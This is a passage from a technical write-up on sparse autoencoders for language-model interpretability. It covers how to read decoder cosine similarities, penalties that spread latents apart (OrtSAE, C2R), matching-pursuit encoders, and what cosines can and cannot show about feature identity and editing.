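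A first search removes dead latents, then links every two remaining latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Engels and colleagues found that a low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster and a high one separated them all, so the cluster for the days of the week appeared only at thresholds in between. It is safer to try a range of thresholds and look for groups that persist. A second search should use absolute cosines, because the directions in an antipodal pair or a triangle have only negative cosines with each other and the first search can't link them.

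The dimension of a cluster's span is the number of singular values clearly above zero in the matrix of its decoder directions. Dalili and Mahdavi instead counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among a cluster's directions. In clusters of more than three latents, the median ratio of latents to dimensions was 1.67 for a Mistral-7B SAE and 2.18 for a GPT-2 SAE. These ratios suggest some shared structure, but 1 is the wrong baseline because even linearly independent directions can exceed it. For example, eleven directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5 span eleven dimensions, but eight components explain 80% of their variance, a ratio of 1.38.

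The next step is to subtract the decoder bias from the activations and project them onto the span. In Goodfire's comparison, this projection showed the shape of a manifold more faithfully than reconstructions from the cluster's latents alone. The plot should include inputs on which none of the cluster's latents fire, since leaving them out can create gaps that aren't in the data.

The last step is to colour each point by the latent that fires most strongly on it and to count how often each pair of latents fires together across all tokens. Counting only the tokens on which the cluster is active would make independent features look negatively correlated. For example, if five independent features each occur on 2% of tokens, any two of them will occur together about a tenth as often as expected from their rates within that subset.

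The table gives rules of thumb for reading the results:

| | Separate features | One tiled quantity | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines | Mostly negative, with small positive ones | High between neighbours, falling with distance | Near 1 |
| Activations in the span | Separate spokes from the bias | A continuous curve or surface | One spoke |
| Firing together | As often as chance predicts, or less | Mainly neighbours, if at all | No fixed pattern |

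If the result is unclear, a wider SAE can help. It may cover a tiled quantity with more latents whose directions are closer together, as the L1 theory's limit of one direction per ray suggests, but it should mostly keep one latent for each separate feature.

### A circle covered by 12 latents

Suppose 12 latents cover a circle centred on the decoder bias, with their directions 30 degrees apart. Each latent has these cosines with the other eleven:

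| Angle | Number of latents | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 2 | 0 |
| 120° | 2 | −0.5 |
| 150° | 2 | −0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 |

A cosine threshold of 0.8 links each latent to its two neighbours, which joins all 12 into one cluster, although each latent has negative cosines with five of the others. A threshold of 0.9 links none of them. The matrix of directions has two singular values of √6 (about 2.45) and the rest are zero, so the cluster spans exactly two dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, each latent gets one sixth of a dimension.

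Six of the 66 pairs are exactly antipodal. Many inputs on the circle lie far from the axis of any one of these pairs and activate other latents. If we looked at a single pair without checking the activations, we might wrongly conclude that its latents split one axis.

The firing pattern depends on the sparsity rule. With a weak L1 penalty and ideal activations, a point between two directions activates both, so each latent fires on one sixth of the circle and shares half of that range with each neighbour. If the quantity is present on 6% of tokens and spread evenly around the circle, each latent fires on 1% of tokens. Neighbours fire together on 0.5% of tokens, 50 times the rate for independent latents, and no other pairs fire together. With TopK and one slot for the plane, each latent fires on its own 30-degree arc and no two fire together. Firing counts alone would then look the same as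 for 12 mutually exclusive features, and only the plot would show that the arcs form a circle.

Separate, independent features are unlikely to produce this arrangement. When neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87, a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.87 for each neighbour. A negative bias could cancel those readings, but it would also reduce the feature's own reading. To restore it, the network would have to multiply every reading by about 7.5, compared with 1.45 for a pentagon, which would also magnify the interference when two features occur together.

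Related features can form a circle without being one continuous quantity. Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on the words that occur together in Wikipedia and web text. Each month of the year was a separate input feature, but the correlations between the words were enough to arrange the months in an ordered circle in the autoencoders' own weights. A ring of latents for the 12 months could therefore reflect how the network packs 12 related words, with no tiling by the SAE.

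A continuous quantity is the better description if real activations fill the gaps between the months or days and neighbouring latents take over from each other gradually. Another check is to move an activation through a gap. When the Goodfire team shifted Llama's activations step by step from one weekday's average to the next, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This suggests that the model can use the positions in between, but not that it normally represents anything there.

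## Changing the arrangement with penalties and other encoders

Whether a crowded group of directions needs fixing depends on why it is crowded. If twelve latents tile a circle that the network really uses, pushing them apart would make the dictionary less accurate. If two latents represent the same feature, it could free one of them for something else. Several research groups have built SAEs that spread their directions further apart than ordinary training does, and another has changed the encoder so that overlap does less harm. (As before, calculations without a named source are the author's own.)

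### The case for separation and the case against

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) argue that high cosines are a sign of latents that combine several features. For example, an SAE might learn a latent for "red square" when "red" and "square" are independent features. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, as in absorption.

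Such combinations appear to be common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one. They found that latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, and that the pieces are often interpretable.

Overlap between decoder directions also makes editing less precise. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding one unit along the first increases the projection onto the second by half a unit.

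The network's own features may overlap, and forcing the decoder directions apart would then misrepresent them. Toy networks place correlated features side by side when they have too few dimensions, and the months of the year can form a circle in which neighbouring months have high cosine similarity. Suppose the network's directions for "cat" and "dog" are 60 degrees apart, and a penalty makes the two latents perpendicular by turning each 15 degrees outwards. To reconstruct a cat of strength 1 exactly, the SAE needs an activation of 0.97 from the "cat" latent and 0.26 from the "dog" latent, so "dog" fires weakly on every cat. If only the "cat" latent fires, the reconstruction misses 7% of the cat vector's squared length.

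### OrtSAE: penalising the nearest neighbour

OrtSAE adds one term to the BatchTopK loss:

```
penalty = γ × average over i of ( max over j ≠ i of dᵢ · dⱼ )²
```

For each latent, the penalty squares the cosine with its nearest neighbour. The maximum uses signed cosines, so the penalty leaves antipodal pairs alone.

Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every training step would take a lot of compute, so Korznikov and colleagues divide them at random into eight chunks and look for neighbours only within each chunk. Any two latents share a chunk on about one step in eight, or roughly 30,000 times over their training run, so no close pair goes unpenalized for long. When they applied the penalty only on every fifth step, at five times the strength, results were similar and training took 4% to 11% longer than for BatchTopK.

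The results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 70, were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

In the first two rows, the L1 dictionary had much closer neighbours than the BatchTopK one at equal L0. The same was true on Llama-3-8B (0.517 against 0.327). This agrees with the result on handwritten digits, but the comparison covers only positive cosines, and the L1 SAE, unlike the BatchTopK one, was trained without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents.

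OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half on both models while losing less than 1% of the variance. For layer 12 of Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues report a reduction of 65%, or 0.17, which implies absorption fell from about 0.26 to 0.09. Their appendix gives 0.15 to 0.20 for what seems to be the same setting, so the reduction may be smaller.

The composition score is harder to interpret. It is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain, using a quarter as many latents. A meta-SAE of that size could reproduce a quarter of the directions exactly and none of the others, which would explain about 25% of the variance even if no two directions had anything in common. OrtSAE's score of 0.34 isn't far above that. Any method that makes directions nearly perpendicular should also lower the score, whether or not its latents are better.

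OrtSAE's claim to find 9% more distinct features has a similar problem. The 9% is the share of OrtSAE latents that had no BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents had no such match among OrtSAE's. Paulo and Belrose found that changing the seed alone also produces unmatched latents, so the comparison needs a second BatchTopK SAE with a different seed as a baseline. Some of the unmatched latents may also be dead. In a later replication at a higher L0, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's.

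Individual examples are more encouraging. One BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen", but its direction was close to a combination of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. We would expect this if the BatchTopK latent had absorbed the general concept.

### Penalising every overlap

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, wanted to make edits more precise. They started from a trained TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 20, and fine-tuned it with this loss:

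```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ + λ × sum over pairs i < j of (dᵢ · dⱼ)²
```

Each step applies the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen latents to save computation. Squaring removes the sign, so the penalty also penalizes antipodal pairs, including any needed to cover both ends of an axis. The formula also assumes decoder columns of fixed length, since shrinking them would otherwise lower the penalty without changing any angle.

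This penalty sums squared cosines, so the Welch bound limits how low it can go. If we read each latent by projecting onto its decoder direction, as Miller and colleagues do in their theory, adding 1 to one latent changes the other readings. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the squares of those changes sum to at least 27.4 on average. The penalty can remove only the excess above this minimum, and random directions already give 28.4. A dictionary full of exact duplicates can also meet the bound, though OrtSAE's penalty would be high for such a dictionary.

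After fine-tuning the SAE, Miller and colleagues froze its decoder, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. They then turned off the latent for one first name, such as "Mike", and turned on the latent for another, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none. Its accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

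This is a direct test of editing, and the improvement is large. But two other measures, which compare the model's text and active latents before and after the swap, improved only with the strongest penalty, and the two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty. There was only one SAE per penalty strength, so we can't tell how much of this is variation between training runs. The model had also learned to work with the altered directions, so the result shows that a network can use nearly perpendicular features but doesn't show that the original network did.

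*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies a related penalty to the top level of a two-level SAE. The penalty pushes each latent's encoder vector to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction. This is arguably a better target, because the dot product of one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder direction determines how much the second latent's feature disturbs the first latent's score. The penalty was meant to discourage duplicates, but the reported benefit is fewer dead latents.

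### C2R: consistency across inputs

L1 and TopK judge each input separately, so two nearly identical latents can divide a feature's inputs between them at no extra cost. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that looks at a whole batch:

```
penalty = λ × average over i of  cᵢ² × ( ‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖ )
```

Here j is latent i's nearest neighbour, and cᵢ is the cosine between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. Zᵢ is the vector of latent i's activations across the batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is its Euclidean norm.

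Suppose a feature occurs with strength 1 on four inputs. If one latent handles all four, its vector of activations over those inputs has length √4 = 2. If two near-duplicates handle two inputs each, their lengths add up to √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. An L1 penalty would be 4 in both cases.

The penalty also discourages absorption. In the earlier example, a parent feature occurs on 25 of every 100 inputs and its perpendicular child on five of those. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 10%, but over 100 inputs it raises the sum of the two lengths from 7.2 to 7.6. The factor cᵢ² widens the difference because it is zero for the separate latents and 0.5 after absorption.

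Ignoring that factor, Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty resists further absorption once the child's latent has taken over a certain share of the parent. For the typical pair they measured, this share is about 10%. The condition held in 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

C2R multiplies its penalty by activation, so it penalizes rare latents less than common ones. OrtSAE's penalty weights all latents equally, even though the reconstruction error gives rare latents very little weight. So if rare features do overlap, OrtSAE is more likely than C2R to distort their directions. This may also help explain why Jin and colleagues found fewer dead latents with C2R (0.9%) than with OrtSAE (4.6%).

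C2R also works with plain TopK. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at k = 100, it lowered the average nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.33 to 0.10 and absorption from 0.27 to 0.08. The reconstructions preserved the model's predictions at least as well as they did without C2R.

### Choosing the number of latents from the input's length

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) assumes the decoder directions are nearly perpendicular instead of training them to be. If the active directions were exactly perpendicular, the activation vector f would have the same length as the input x, by Pythagoras' theorem. The paper's encoder, top-AFA, therefore sorts the activations from largest to smallest and keeps adding latents until the two lengths match as closely as possible. For an input of length 5 and activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1,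 it keeps the first two, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. An extra loss term, (‖f‖ − ‖x‖)², penalizes the difference between the two lengths.

Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this approximation, but the bound is useful only if the largest absolute cosine is below about 1 divided by the number of latents. Their GPT-2 SAEs have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, so the largest absolute cosine would have to be below about 0.00008, but the Welch bound shows that it is at least about 0.035. The approximation can still be good in practice. For random directions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the squared lengths typically differ by about 5% or less.

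The larger problem is that the resulting SAEs aren't sparse. With the recommended setting, between 2,037 and 2,104 latents were active on each input, nearly three for every dimension. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but BatchTopK did about as well with 1,024 active latents. The method also requires choosing a loss weight instead of k. On layer 6, raising that weight from 1/128 to 1/16 increased L0 from 315 to 2,344. Lee and colleagues don't test absorption, probing or interventions. With so many latents active, the loss should constrain the angles between directions very little, so the method is a poor choice for reducing overlap.

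### Matching pursuit: tolerating overlap

An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, so two overlapping latents can both respond to the same part of the input. The matching-pursuit SAE, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), avoids this by choosing latents one at a time:

1. Start with the input minus the decoder bias, and call this the residual.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, and use that product as its activation.
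3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the chosen number of steps is reached.

In the earlier example with the input (3, 1, 0.2), TopK chose the first axis and the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), for an error of 3.64. Matching pursuit also starts with the first axis, with an activation of 3, which leaves (0, 1, 0.2). The dot product of this remainder with the second axis is 1, and with the overlapping direction only 0.8, so matching pursuit chooses the second axis, and the error falls to 0.04 without any change to the decoder directions.

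The design is meant for features with conditional orthogonality, which means that directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. For example, "cat" and "dog" could have a cosine of 0.5 as long as both were perpendicular to "mammal". The "dog" direction would then contain only what distinguishes dogs from other mammals. A "dog" latent that absorbed "mammal" would violate the condition. OrtSAE and C2R penalise overlap between levels, which suggests a fault, but also overlap within a level, which may be real.

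Each step of matching pursuit leaves a residual that is perpendicular to the decoder direction just chosen. It may not stay perpendicular to directions chosen earlier, because subtracting an overlapping direction can put part of an earlier one back. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that in practice the residual is often nearly perpendicular to all of them. In tests on an artificial tree of concepts, only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between them. The other tests used models that process images, or images and text, so we don't know whether it would have the same advantage on a language model.

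Matching pursuit leaves the incentive for absorption in place. If "mammal" and "dog" have separate latents, reconstructing a dog takes two steps. If the "dog" latent includes the "mammal" direction, one step is enough, which leaves a step for another feature. When steps are scarce, training should favour absorption for the same reason as it does with TopK.

One practical advantage over TopK is that we can add steps after training, since an extra step never increases the error. The main drawback is speed, because each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, and 70 active latents require 70 comparisons in sequence.

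### Does a lower cosine mean better features?

A low cosine in OrtSAE or C2R shows only that training met its target, so we need other tests to find out whether the latents are better. Jin and colleagues provide several for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at k = 100. The cosines and absorption rates in the table are averages over five seeds. The last two columns give scores on the two latent-removal tests from the AbsTopK comparison, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

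| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Correlation removal | Probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

All three alternatives improve on BatchTopK, so lower cosines are associated with better latents to some extent. But the Matryoshka SAE, which has no penalty on cosines, does better than C2R and OrtSAE on every measure except the cosine. Jin and colleagues write that C2R has the best absorption in this comparison, but their figures contradict this. The ranges for C2R and OrtSAE overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain.

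Other results from the same experiments make the cosine look even less reliable as a sign of absorption. With a weaker penalty, C2R had a cosine of 0.168, close to the Matryoshka SAE's, but its absorption rate of 0.135 was nearly four times as high. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, the cosine rose to 0.57 while absorption fell to 0.026, though reconstruction also got worse, which may have contributed. On Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK had a cosine of 0.27 but an absorption rate below 1%, so the kind of absorption that the test detects can't explain most of the overlap there.

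The penalties can push directions further apart than random ones. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.09. C2R reached 0.078 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Related features should have closer neighbours than random directions do, so a value this low suggests the penalty has also removed some real overlap.

Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE roughly matched BatchTopK on sparse probing, RAVEL and how well a language model could explain its latents. Most of OrtSAE's gains are in absorption and the two removal tests. The absorption test relies heavily on the first letters of words, and the 2026 audit questioned the removal tests.

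It also isn't clear how these penalties reduce absorption. Chanin and colleagues found overlaps of only 0.05 to 0.15 between absorbing latents and the parent feature, and a penalty on squared cosines hardly affects overlaps that small. The penalty may reduce absorption mainly in cases with larger overlaps, or by changing how the SAE develops early in training.

The evidence is good enough to try C2R or OrtSAE when absorption is the problem, as long as we measure absorption itself before and after. It doesn't justify choosing one SAE over another just because its decoder directions are further apart.

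### Choosing a remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute cosine well above its value at larger k | k too low, so latents mix features | Retrain with a larger k | Several training runs |
| Strongly opposed latents that often fire together | k too high | Retrain with a smaller k | Higher reconstruction error |
| Dense opposed latents that almost never fire together | One axis split between two latents | Analyse the pair as one signed quantity, or use AbsTopK | None for the analysis; AbsTopK needs retraining and can join unrelated meanings |
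| Near-duplicates that fire in the same contexts | Ordinary sparsity rules don't discourage them | C2R or OrtSAE | Slightly longer training; possible distortion of related features |
| General latent silent where its feature is clearly present | Absorption | Matryoshka SAE, or C2R if reconstruction matters more | Lower reconstruction quality for Matryoshka |
| Editing one latent disturbs others | Overlapping directions | Almost-orthogonal SAE, with the model fine-tuned around it | The edited model is no longer the original |
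| Many dead latents | Some latents get no training signal | Auxiliary loss, or the elastic-net SAE | The elastic net explained less variance on real activations |
| Close neighbours that tile a continuous quantity | The network's own geometry | Keep the directions and interpret the latents as a group | More work to interpret |
| Related features overlap and the encoder counts their shared part twice | All latents scored at once | Matching-pursuit SAE | Slow, sequential encoding; little evidence on language models |

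## What the arrangement lets an interpreter conclude

People rarely measure decoder cosines for their own sake. They use them to argue that two latents are the same feature or have opposite meanings, that a latent detects a known feature, or that editing one latent will leave the others alone. Each of these conclusions needs evidence that the decoder doesn't contain. (Calculations without a named source are again the author's own.)

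### A high cosine and the same feature

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines three kinds of similarity between latents j and k:

```
decoder:     dⱼ · dₖ
activation:  mean(fⱼfₖ) / √( mean(fⱼ²) × mean(fₖ²) )
causal:      mean(eⱼ · eₖ) / √( mean(‖eⱼ‖²) × mean(‖eₖ‖²) )
```

Here eⱼ is the change in the model's output, such as its scores for the next token, when we remove latent j's contribution fⱼdⱼ from the activation vector. All three measures equal 1 for a perfect match. Decoder and activation similarity don't constrain each other, but causal similarity depends on both. If the rest of the model acts on these changes as a fixed linear map J, then:

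```
causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ
```

Under this assumption, two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if their directions are identical. J can also change the angle between two directions. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the decoder directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, scaled to length one, have a cosine of 0.98. But if the later layers respond only to the v component, adding one direction has the opposite effect to adding the other. Conversely, two perpendicular directions have the same effect if the later layers respond only to the component along their sum.

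These examples are constructed, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* reports no causal similarities for trained SAEs. But Sun and colleagues found that language models have directions with little direct effect on the next token, so a large shared component with no visible effect is plausible.

The criteria can conflict in a trained SAE. For example, Zhang and Wang's near-duplicates for "the" and for possessives have similar effects but almost never fire together, so one could probably replace the other for steering, but they aren't interchangeable for monitoring text.

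A latent's nearest neighbour in another dictionary, measured by decoder cosine, is not always a good match. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on embeddings of scientific abstracts (vectors that each summarise a whole text). They paired each latent in a larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. An extremely high cosine was a good sign of a match in these SAEs, since such pairs also had similar activations and similar automatically written labels. Some other latents had little in common with their nearest neighbour in either meaning or activation.

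Decoder cosines can also miss matches. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compares five TopK SAEs with 64 latents each, trained from different seeds on a tiny language model. Only 1.1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while about 30% had one with an activation similarity of at least 0.7. But the two thresholds aren't equivalent. Activations are never negative, so even independent latents have a positive activation similarity. If two independent latents each fire on 70% of tokens, always at the same strength, their activation similarity is 0.7. Ordinary correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first. It lowers the average similarity of one-to-one matches from 0.57 to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for decoder cosines.

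A match can also be partial. The same study weights each latent by its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then uses optimal transport to assign the weight in one dictionary to latents in another, favoring similar latents. For two latents that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my", the method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first does, and a good deal more.

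Squared cosines give a limit on how many pairs can overlap strongly. Every pair with an absolute cosine of at least τ adds at least τ² to the sum of squared cosines, so:

```
share of pairs with |cosine| ≥ τ   ≤   mean squared cosine / τ²
```

The mean squared cosine is easy to compute from the decoder's singular values, without comparing every pair. For a random dictionary of the Gemma example's shape, it is about 1/2,304. The bound then allows at most 0.09% of pairs to reach 0.7, or an average of 29 neighbours per latent. The true number is almost certainly zero, so the bound is loose. It can rule out widespread duplication but can't establish whether two particular latents match.

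### A negative cosine and opposite meaning

Antonyms in Gemma Scope had cosines near zero, and the most opposed pair had unrelated labels. Bal's toy network shows more clearly that opposite directions don't imply related features. Its features are independent random numbers with no meaning, yet two of them have directions with a cosine of −0.9998 because this arrangement saves space.

Adding each direction separately to the same inputs and comparing the results is a better test of opposition than causal similarity. The two latents of a split axis almost never fire together, so their causal similarity is near zero under the linear assumption, even if their effects are exactly opposite. For dense pairs whose meaning seems to depend on the text, the comparison should cover several texts.

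### Why the encoder and decoder directions differ

O'Neill and colleagues give the usual explanation, that an encoder vector tilts away from its decoder direction to reduce interference from overlapping features. The size of the tilt depends on the overlap.

Suppose two features have unit directions d₁ and d₂ with cosine c. An encoder vector that responds to the first feature but not the second must be perpendicular to d₂, so it points along d₁ − cd₂. Its cosine with d₁ is √(1 − c²), which is 0.87 for c = 0.5 and 0.6 for c = 0.8.

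Many weak overlaps can tilt an encoder vector away from its decoder direction as much as one strong overlap can. If an encoder vector is orthogonal to r random directions in n dimensions and otherwise as close as possible to its decoder direction, the cosine between the two is about √(1 − r/n). In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 100 such directions lower the cosine only to 0.98, but 1,728 lower it to 0.5, the median that Nanda reported for another SAE. An encoder vector may also tilt away from directions in which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions have latents.

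A low encoder-decoder cosine makes the decoder direction a poor guide to when the latent fires, but it is not a fault in itself. For example, with c = 0.5, an input that contains only the second feature, at strength 4, has a projection of 2 on d₁. The first latent's score is still zero if its encoder vector is perpendicular to d₂ and there is no bias.

### Does a latent near a feature's direction detect it?

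Bal tested this in the toy network from the discussion of k, where the true features are known. The network receives 32 features, but its training loss gives each one 10% less weight than the one before, and it drops the ten least important. Bal matched each of the other 22 to the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with it, and again used 0.90 as the cutoff for recovery.

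Bal also repeated Gao and colleagues' test for shrinkage at an L0 of about 4, where TopK recovered every feature and L1 recovered only 77%. In this test, the L1 activations rose by 22.5% on average, while the TopK activations hardly changed.

Bal then ran interventions on two TopK SAEs, one with k = 4 and one with k = 13, but on none of the L1 SAEs. For each feature, the test used inputs containing only that feature, set the matched latent's activation to zero and passed the reconstruction through the toy network's output layer:

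```
ablation specificity = average drop in the feature's own output
                       / average size of the change in the other features' outputs
```

A value near 1 means that removing the latent disturbs other features about as much as its own. A latent that never fires gets a value of 0, because there is nothing to remove. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings meant to make the results exactly repeatable:

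| | First run, k = 4 | First run, k = 13 | Rerun, k = 4 | Rerun, k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 100% | 11% | 100% | 82% |
| Matched latent never fires | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median ablation specificity | 169 | 0 | 134 | 68 |

(The first run's recovery rates are averages over three seeds. The rerun's last two rows cover only recovered features, so its medians aren't directly comparable with the first run's.)

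In the first run, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was r = 0.657 across both SAEs. Better-aligned latents tended to have more specific effects, but cosine explained only about 43% of the variation in log specificity. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and Bal doesn't explain how the silent latents were included in this figure. In the rerun, which used only latents that fired, the correlation was 0.859 for k = 4 and 0.471 for k = 13. The k = 13 estimate uses only 18 latents, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0 to 0.77.

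Bal states in the abstract that up to 77% of features that passed the 0.90 cutoff had a matched latent that never fired. That figure comes from 17 of 22 features, but some of the 17 were below the cutoff, and Bal names only one that was above it.

In the first run at k = 13, the SAEs matched features no better than random directions would. With 128 random directions in 8 dimensions, the same shape as Bal's dictionaries, a typical feature's best match has an absolute cosine of about 0.83, and about 11% of features pass 0.90, which is the recovery rate Bal measured. About half of such chance matches would point away from their feature, so it isn't surprising that many of the matched latents never fired.

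The rerun recovered 82% of the features with the same k, up from 11% in the first run. Bal says that the exact counts changed but the qualitative finding did not. However, the increase is far larger than the variation between the first run's seeds (a standard deviation of 6 points), and it weakens the earlier evidence from this network that recovery collapses when k is too high.

### Two kinds of inert latent

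Bal calls a latent causally inert if it matches a feature but never fires when that feature is present. The audit distinguishes two causes.

The first cause of inert matches is that the network can place two features in opposite directions. In the k = 4 rerun, features 1 and 8 were opposite, and latent 78 pointed towards feature 1. Latent 78 was also the best match for feature 8, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, although the signed cosine was negative. It fired on every test input containing feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535, and on none containing feature 8. Because the encoder passes only positive values, one latent can't represent two opposite features. All five inert matches in the rerun, across both SAEs, had this cause.

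A latent that is useless for monitoring a feature, as these were, can still be effective for changing it. When Bal set latent 78 to a negative value, which its encoder can never produce, feature 8's output rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs changed.

Bal argues that better training can't remove structural inertness, because it comes from the network's geometry. But the failure also depends on matching by absolute cosine. A search by signed cosine would at least have ruled out latent 78. The SAE still has to reconstruct inputs that contain only feature 8, and unless the decoder bias supplies most of that reconstruction, the SAE needs other latents that point towards the feature. Bal doesn't report whether any of them detects it.

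In the second, competitive kind, a latent has a reasonable decoder direction, but other latents outscore it in the TopK selection. The clearest case is a feature in the k = 13 SAE with a cosine of 0.924 and no opposite partner. It was counted as recovered but inert on Windows and not on Linux, apparently because of tiny rounding differences. Bal also attributes most of the 17 silent latents in the first run to competition, but chance-level matching could explain many of them.

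This small synthetic study tested only one feature at a time, and its repeatable version trained each SAE only once. It shows that a cosine near 1 in absolute value doesn't guarantee detection, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

Bal made a first attempt to measure this with a released SAE for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, the concept's direction was the average activation on eight prompts about it minus the average on eight other prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 to the concept's direction, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept's prompts. With just seven cases, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from below 1% to 58%.

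One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves the cause open but suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions for them. The estimated concept directions may also share a component that comes from how Bal wrote the prompts, and templated prompts did increase the number of shared matches.

### Can we edit near-perpendicular directions independently?

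As O'Neill and colleagues note, changing a latent's activation and then decoding is the same as adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the vector. We can therefore calculate how an edit changes the projection onto any other direction. Suppose we add 5 units along d₁, which has a cosine of −0.3 with d₂:

```
change in projection on d₂ = 5 × (−0.3) = −1.5
```

Adding 5 units along d₁ lowers the projection onto d₂ by 1.5. This change is probably negligible if projections onto d₂ usually have a standard deviation of 10, but it is three standard deviations if they have one of 0.5. The effect also depends on whether the second feature is present and how strong it is. A feature with strength 1 could disappear, while one with strength 10 would lose 15%. If the feature is absent and the network applies something like a ReLU to the projection, lowering it further may have no effect. Subtracting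 5 units along d₁ instead raises the projection by 1.5, which could make an absent feature look present.

The second latent's activation may change by a different amount, because its score changes by 5 times the dot product of its encoder vector with d₁. If the encoder vector is perpendicular to d₁, the score doesn't change, but the output of a linear probe along d₂ would still change by −1.5. An edit can therefore have side effects even if the other latents are unchanged when the edited vector is re-encoded.

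We can cancel the overlap by adding 0.3 units of d₂ for every unit of d₁. This leaves the projection on d₂ unchanged and raises the projection on d₁ by 0.91 per unit of d₁, so raising it by 5 takes about 5.5 units. The correction makes sense if the overlap comes from the SAE, for example because k is too low and latents mix features. If the network places the two features at this angle, the first feature normally lowers the projection on d₂, and cancelling that effect could create a vector that rarely occurs in the network.

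Smaller cosines reduce these effects but don't guarantee independent edits, for several reasons:

- **Many edits add up.** In the Gemma example, 5 units along one random direction typically change the projection on another by about 0.1. Adding 5 units along each of 50 random directions typically changes it by about 0.7.
- **Activations can be large.** The absorbing latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, but it fired strongly enough to carry the information the model used for spelling.
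- **Normalisation affects every component.** Language models rescale their activation vectors between layers. Adding 50 perpendicular units to a vector of length 100 increases its length to 112, and scaling it back to 100 shrinks all the original components by 11%.
- **Later layers can combine directions.** Two perpendicular directions can change the same output, as in the example where the model responds only to their sum.

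O'Neill and colleagues tested edits in a search engine for scientific papers. They set one active latent in a query's embedding to zero and raised another that had been inactive. A language model then compared the search results from before and after the edit, and chose from five options which topics had gained or lost weight. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. This is good evidence that the edits had the intended effect, but a choice between five topics can't rule out small changes to thousands of other latents.

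### What to report beside a cosine

| Report | Details | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
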